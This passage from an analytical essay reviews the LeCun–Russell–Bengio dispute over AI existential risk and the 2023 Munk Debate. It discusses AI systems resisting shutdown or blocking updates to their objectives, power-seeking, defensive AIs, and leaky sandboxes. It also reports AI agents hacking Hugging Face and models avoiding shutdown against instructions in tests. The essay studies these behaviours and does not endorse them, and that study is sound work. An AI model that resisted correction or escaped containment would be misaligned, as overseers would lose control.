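Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain about what people value should leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to it. A coffee-fetching robot built this way could treat a person reaching for its off switch as a sign that the person no longer wanted coffee.

### LeCun's five safeguards

The penalty in the objective was only one of five protections LeCun listed. The first was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of any task with an end, and it is a good reason to prefer such tasks. But Russell's robot disables the human before it delivers the coffee, and a goal like making as much money as possible never ends.

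In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio gives a more general account of how safeguard terms in the objective fail. He imagines an AI with a goal G and a safety specification S, probably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach G without violating any interpretation of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, much as corporate lawyers look for ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. A more capable system would find more loopholes.

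LeCun also wanted a mechanism for adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared. He argued that humans have education and laws for this purpose, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can modify their objectives directly. He added that societies even correct the values of "super-human" entities such as corporations and governments. But he conceded that this sometimes fails, and he called the failures a more immediate existential threat than AI, so the comparison is not very reassuring. An update mechanism also has the same weakness as an off switch. A robot that maximises coffee deliveries would expect to make fewer of them after an update that made it care about other things, so it has a reason to block the update.

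LeCun wrote that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his own argument. Facebook's platform was not especially smart, he said, but it was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the side effects and corrected them. Both men were partly right, because Facebook made the kind of mistake that LeCun said only stupid designers would make, and then fixed it as he said designers would. But its software could not resist the change, so the episode is little evidence of whether people could correct a machine that could resist.

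The fourth protection LeCun described was physical. He argued that even the most intelligent machine is limited by physics and vulnerable to attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence can overcome any physical limit, but it works less well for software that can run on many computers at once. The virus is also a poor example because it can kill people but not machines. Bengio later argued that a rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it without the fear of infection that restrains human attackers.

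LeCun's last resort was a second AI whose only job would be to neutralise the dangerous one. He first proposed this in 2016, in a Facebook post that he marked as not really serious, and Muehlhauser chose not to answer that part. LeCun reasoned that a rogue general AI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world, while the specialist could devote everything to destroying the rogue AI, and so would win if the two had equal computing power. By 2019 he was listing the idea without marking it as unserious, and saying that the specialist would win "every time".

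Specialised machines often win at narrow tasks, and LeCun gave the example of a $30 toy that beats people at chess. But chess players start with equal forces and know the rules. A defensive AI would have to find the rogue system and guess its plan, and a surprise attack might succeed before it could respond. Bengio made this objection in 2024, adding that the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The defender would also need value alignment, meaning that its own objective and behaviour match what people want. LeCun compared the defender to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems, but it would have to obey that limit too.

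LeCun also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second evaluates whether they look real. Bengio, who helped invent the design, replied that networks used as evaluators tend to be biased. If the evaluator stays fixed, the first network ends up producing only one kind of output that passes the evaluation.

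### What the debate left open

Bengio thought the dispute depended on whether people could solve value alignment. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He wrote that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, while Russell was not. If failure would kill eight billion people, a 0.1 percent chance of failure is an expected loss of eight million lives. Bengio also warned that one careless or power-hungry person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones.

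LeCun thought both sides accepted that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Existential threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that nobody designed climate change, although fossil fuel companies had anticipated it decades earlier while pursuing profit. Bengio worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

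Turner later called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified the AI's environment and likely objectives, then debated how probable it was that seeking power would be its best strategy. Russell had shown that disabling the human was best in one small model. Zador had guessed that killing all humans would almost never be best, but had no way to calculate how often it would be. Turner did think the essay raised a good question: if people choose the objective, why would they choose one that rewards seeking power?

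He has since added that reward is a signal that shapes an AI system during training, and that the finished system need not have reward as its goal. This caveat also applies to the coffee robot, because Russell's calculation describes a perfect maximiser of coffee deliveries and does not predict what a given training process will produce.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives a stronger argument for LeCun's side than the orangutan example. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI that would not seize it. The case for fearing an AI takeover requires many AI systems to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the usual informal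 arguments nor the theorems proved by Turner and others show that they would.

Thorstad also tested one of Russell's examples, in which a superintelligent system gives every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer is weak evidence of what it would actually do, but this one counts against the idea of a machine too literal-minded to understand what people mean.

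In tests run in 2025 and 2026, some language models acted to avoid shutdown in artificial scenarios, sometimes despite instructions to allow it. These results make it hard to maintain that only evolution can produce such behaviour. They are far from showing that AI systems would pursue power at humanity's expense, which Thorstad considers unproven. But the lack of proof doesn't establish LeCun's view that the risk is tiny, because an unproven risk could still be large.

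### Is dangerous AI too far off to worry about?

LeCun's argument from timing applies regardless of what machines would want. In 2016 he wrote that any risk of an AI apocalypse was at least a few decades away. Muehlhauser agreed, and said that people worried about AI had been saying so all along. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they didn't have even a hint of a design for autonomous AI. He argued that existing systems learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to any objective, so they could not deviate from it.

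He kept this view as language models improved. In 2023 he told TIME that they were an "off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines, and that nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control machines smarter than people. He told Lex Fridman that year that he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer.

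Bengio had also thought in 2019 that such machines were not imminent. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said ChatGPT made him realise how much faster AI was advancing than he had expected. He had known the safety arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. By 2024 he was arguing that there was no reason to wait even if the machines were far off, because laws and treaties can take decades to put in place and nobody knows when the machines will arrive.

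LeCun's case rested partly on the claim that essentially no AI system is autonomous, which was reasonable in 2019 but is no longer true. By late 2026, AI agents were completing long software projects and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) links the incident to researchers' fears that safety work is lagging behind.

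His current argument is narrower. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, covered by the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but said the physical world is much less predictable. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports a similar comparison from a talk in Paris: a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

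LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun wants systems that ignore unpredictable details and predict a simplified version of the scene. He calls this a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with a world model could compare possible actions and plan, which he says a pure language model cannot do.

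AI's limited ability to understand and act in the physical world makes some takeover scenarios harder, since an AI that cannot run power stations or factories still depends on people. But Bengio argued in 2024 that AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability. A system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and quickly produce more capable successors, including better robots. Hacking also doesn't require understanding the physical world.

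LeCun's alternative may also bring Russell's problem closer. He says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, and he wants them to take a target state and search for the actions that lead to it. That is much more like the coffee robot than the systems of 2019 were. His solution is to hard-wire guardrails that the system's outputs cannot violate, and he told TIME that designing them is somewhat like writing laws for people. Bengio's point about loopholes applies to that comparison. LeCun also told Manyika that people will remain the boss of AI systems smarter than themselves, much as professors direct talented doctoral students, but this doesn't explain why the machines would obey.

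LeCun's last argument is that nobody will build unsafe systems, or at least not for long. He told TIME that worrying about a superintelligence that takes over as soon as someone turns it on is like imagining that engineers in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested jet. Decades of careful work made airliners safe. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error. Bengio doubts that companies will always be so careful, because the profitable choice is not always the safe one, as happened with fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide.

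Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called recent incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but the sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But in 2019 he had found it absurd that people clever enough to build very powerful machines would fail to make them safe, and one of the world's leading AI companies designed these sandboxes. Engineers can learn from such accidents, as they did with jets, as long as no early accident is an existential catastrophe.

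## What did the 2023 Munk Debate show?

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a Munk Debate in Toronto, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* reports that the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall. Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor who works on AI and cognitive science, had already debated Stuart Russell on a similar resolution in a 2021 podcast. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced the podcast in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

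The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-made summary of the debate recording.

### The case for the resolution

Tegmark argued that more powerful technology can do more damage, and that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. He described three ways this might happen. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI to do it. Or people might hand over control voluntarily, because companies, armies and countries run by AI would outcompete those run by humans. Humans would then no longer be in charge or economically useful.

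LeCun responded to the concern about malicious users by saying that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have more powerful AI. He said social networks already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. That example is reassuring only about harms that people can contain after they begin, as when a network removes a post an hour late. Nobody can recall an engineered virus after its release. Mitchell gave a stronger answer, which was that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online, and that a plot to destroy humanity would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology, with or without AI. She told Griffiths that the bad actor was the only plausible scenario she had heard, but she didn't believe AI would give such people a new way to destroy humanity.

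The opponents responded to the argument about gradual loss of control by saying that AI might not make companies more competitive, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to think. The other side replied that people could still compete with their brains when machines outdid their muscles, but would have nothing left to compete with if AI became superhuman. This reply is persuasive if such AI arrives, but Mitchell doubted that it would any time soon.

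Bengio argued that AI might pose an existential threat. He said that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason an artificial one could not match it, and that digital computers have the added advantage of sharing what they learn. He expected machines as smart as humans within a few years to a few decades. Once they were widely available, he told Griffiths, it was "almost certain" that someone would instruct them, deliberately or by mistake, in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. He also repeated the argument from the 2019 exchange that self-preservation is an instrumental goal.

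The reply was that human intelligence is adapted to human bodies, needs and societies, and that people had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s. Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. But forecasts have also put progress too far in the future. Tegmark told Griffiths that only three years earlier, most AI researchers thought machines were decades away from mastering language.

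### Two different cases against it

LeCun and Mitchell voted the same way for reasons that partly contradict each other. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually and thought engineers would make them safe. Engineers would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved properly, and only then build a smarter one. He told Griffiths that if safety proved impossible, people would stop building such machines, as they had stopped pursuing nuclear-powered cars and rockets after the 1950s. His own design would control a machine through objectives and built-in constraints, including something like empathy.

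LeCun was less certain about this design than his conclusion suggests. He told Griffiths that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later said "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." He also called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. The bet has about eighteen months left, and language models still underlie the leading AI systems.

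Bengio gave the most direct reply to LeCun. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a commentary on the recording, quotes him as saying that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Tegmark objected that refining a technology step by step works only when the technology's power is limited. He thought the first serious mistake with superhuman AI might leave no chance to correct it.

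Mitchell thought there was nothing yet to make safe. She told Griffiths that existing systems had no desires or agency and lacked the knowledge that people gain by acting in the world from infancy, much of which nobody has written down. She also thought the press exaggerated what AI could do. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had suggested hiring a worker and had typed everything in.

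She also addressed the possibility that superintelligence would arrive. She considered it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but lacked the common sense to see that someone who asks it to fix climate change does not want it to exterminate humanity. Her opponents replied that intelligence is a tool and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. They identified the gap in her argument, which is that a machine could understand what people want and have no motive to provide it.

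Mitchell's other main point was that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as disinformation and bias. She compared such talk to baseless fears about vaccines, which can lead people to restrict something useful. Bengio replied that there is plenty of evidence that AI systems have been growing more intelligent, whereas there is none for a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn.

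The risk can be split into two factors that are multiplied together: the chance that superhuman AI arrives in a given period, and the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it does. Of the two opponents, Mitchell mostly argued that the first factor was close to zero for the foreseeable future, while LeCun mostly argued that the second was. Either argument is enough to defeat the resolution if it is right. But together they don't show a shared expert judgement that AI is safe, because someone who accepted LeCun's view of what machines will become and Mitchell's view that nobody yet understands how to build them might well be worried.

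### Did anyone appeal to the majority?

Neither side appears to have appealed on stage to what most AI researchers believe about extinction. When Griffiths asked LeCun about Hinton, LeCun said only that "some of us" had thought about the subject for a long time and disagreed, but four months later he was invoking the "vast majority" of AI scientists and engineers.

The other side relied more on authority, but cited famous names rather than a majority. Tegmark told Griffiths that a "who's who in AI" had just signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Bengio used a figure of 10 to 50 percent, and *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk...* (Karl von Wendt, 2023) first reported it as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. A commenter who was evidently Bengio corrected this, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI. It came from a show of hands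 among researchers at a workshop on reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, and most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety. The show of hands was about a different question, and a poll of one room is no better a measure of the field than LeCun's impression of a silent majority.

### Possible or likely?

Much of the disagreement came from the word "poses". Tegmark said that he and Bengio were only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", and he told the audience before the final vote that even a small chance was enough. LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both statements can be true. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which, by von Wendt's account, Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, a chance that is above zero but that most people would call negligible.

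If any chance above zero makes the resolution true, LeCun had already conceded it. But Tegmark's estimate, according to von Wendt, was above 10 percent, at least ten million times LeCun's figure. Both men could avoid this disagreement because of how the resolution was worded. Mitchell declined to give a number but accepted that nobody could put the risk at exactly zero.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, lists five other ways the speakers talked past each other. Byrnes favours the resolution and puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years above 10 percent, but he criticises his own side too.

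Byrnes's point about safety efforts helps explain the exchange between LeCun and Bengio. Fires rarely spread through modern cities because fire departments and building codes prevent it. An outside observer can therefore say that such fires are not much of a problem, while the fire chief has to take them very seriously. LeCun was estimating the risk that would remain after engineers had done their safety work, while Bengio and Tegmark were explaining why someone has to do that work. Byrnes thought this difference caused only a little of the confusion. But it matters for LeCun's position, because a low risk estimate that depends on safety work is a poor argument for doing less of it.

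Byrnes also complained that all four speakers kept discussing when powerful AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the resolution mentioned neither. He wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. But Bengio told Griffiths in their interview that people needed to start working on the problem whether they had three years or 30.

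Mitchell's confidence about timing is harder to defend. Byrnes shares her view that language models are a dead end, but he notes that other researchers are working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and robots that learn through their bodies. He argues that nobody should be 99 percent sure that none of this work will succeed within 30 years, which is a shorter period than cities use when planning infrastructure.

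He also objected to Mitchell's demand for scientific evidence of the threat. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, he wrote, nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of the danger, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. The analogy shows that a risk can be real without such a model, but it is less effective against Mitchell, who doubted that there was any comparable threat in sight. Tim Scarfe and David Foster took her side on the podcast MLST. They thought Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction, and they criticised Bengio for speculating about machines that want to preserve themselves. They also found LeCun too vague about the limits of current systems.

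In response to Mitchell's point about distraction, Byrnes said that any problem could be called a distraction from another, and that her argument assumed the resolution was false. Mitchell is right if the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million, but if it is above 10 percent, attention to it is hardly a distraction from disinformation. Her argument therefore can't help anyone decide which number is closer to the truth.

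All four speakers also strayed into policy, as LeCun did again that October when he linked extinction to open-source AI. Byrnes considers the risk very large, yet he was weakly against a ban on big training runs. Tegmark, who was promoting a six-month pause in 2023, went further in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), where he argued for banning superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) name Mitchell among the critics of the "existential risk narrative".

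The speakers even disagreed about what counts as existential. Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers more than extinction. In line with that definition, Bengio argued that losing control to machines would count even if people survived. Mitchell had told Griffiths that an existential risk was one that would "essentially kill off all of humanity", which is much harder to bring about.

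### The votes

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, declared a provisional draw, and promised to email ticket holders a ballot.

Published results give the opponents a gain of either 3 or 4 points. A reader of von Wendt's article copied the final count from the organisers' page as 64 percent for and 36 percent against, with a stated gain of 4 percent for the opponents. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reported 4 percent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now lists the result as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)". Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, while the rounded figures of 67 and 64 percent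 are 3 points apart.

LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains support during the debate. Nearly two-thirds of voters in the final ballot still backed the resolution.

The gain is also about what one would expect if both sides had been equally persuasive, because the side that starts with fewer votes has more people to win over. If a tenth of each camp had changed its mind, the supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving them with 63.6 percent, which rounds to the final 64.

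Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 points is the net shift. It would have been the same if 10 people in every 100 had moved one way and 7 the other. The shift may not reflect any change of mind, because the people who returned the e-mail ballot, whose number is unknown, may have differed from those who voted in the hall.

The votes are not evidence for or against LeCun's majority claim. The voters had bought tickets to a debate in Toronto, and nobody selected them to represent AI researchers or even the general public. The yes-or-no question was also ambiguous. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent could have voted for the resolution because the risk was above zero, or against it because catastrophe was unlikely.
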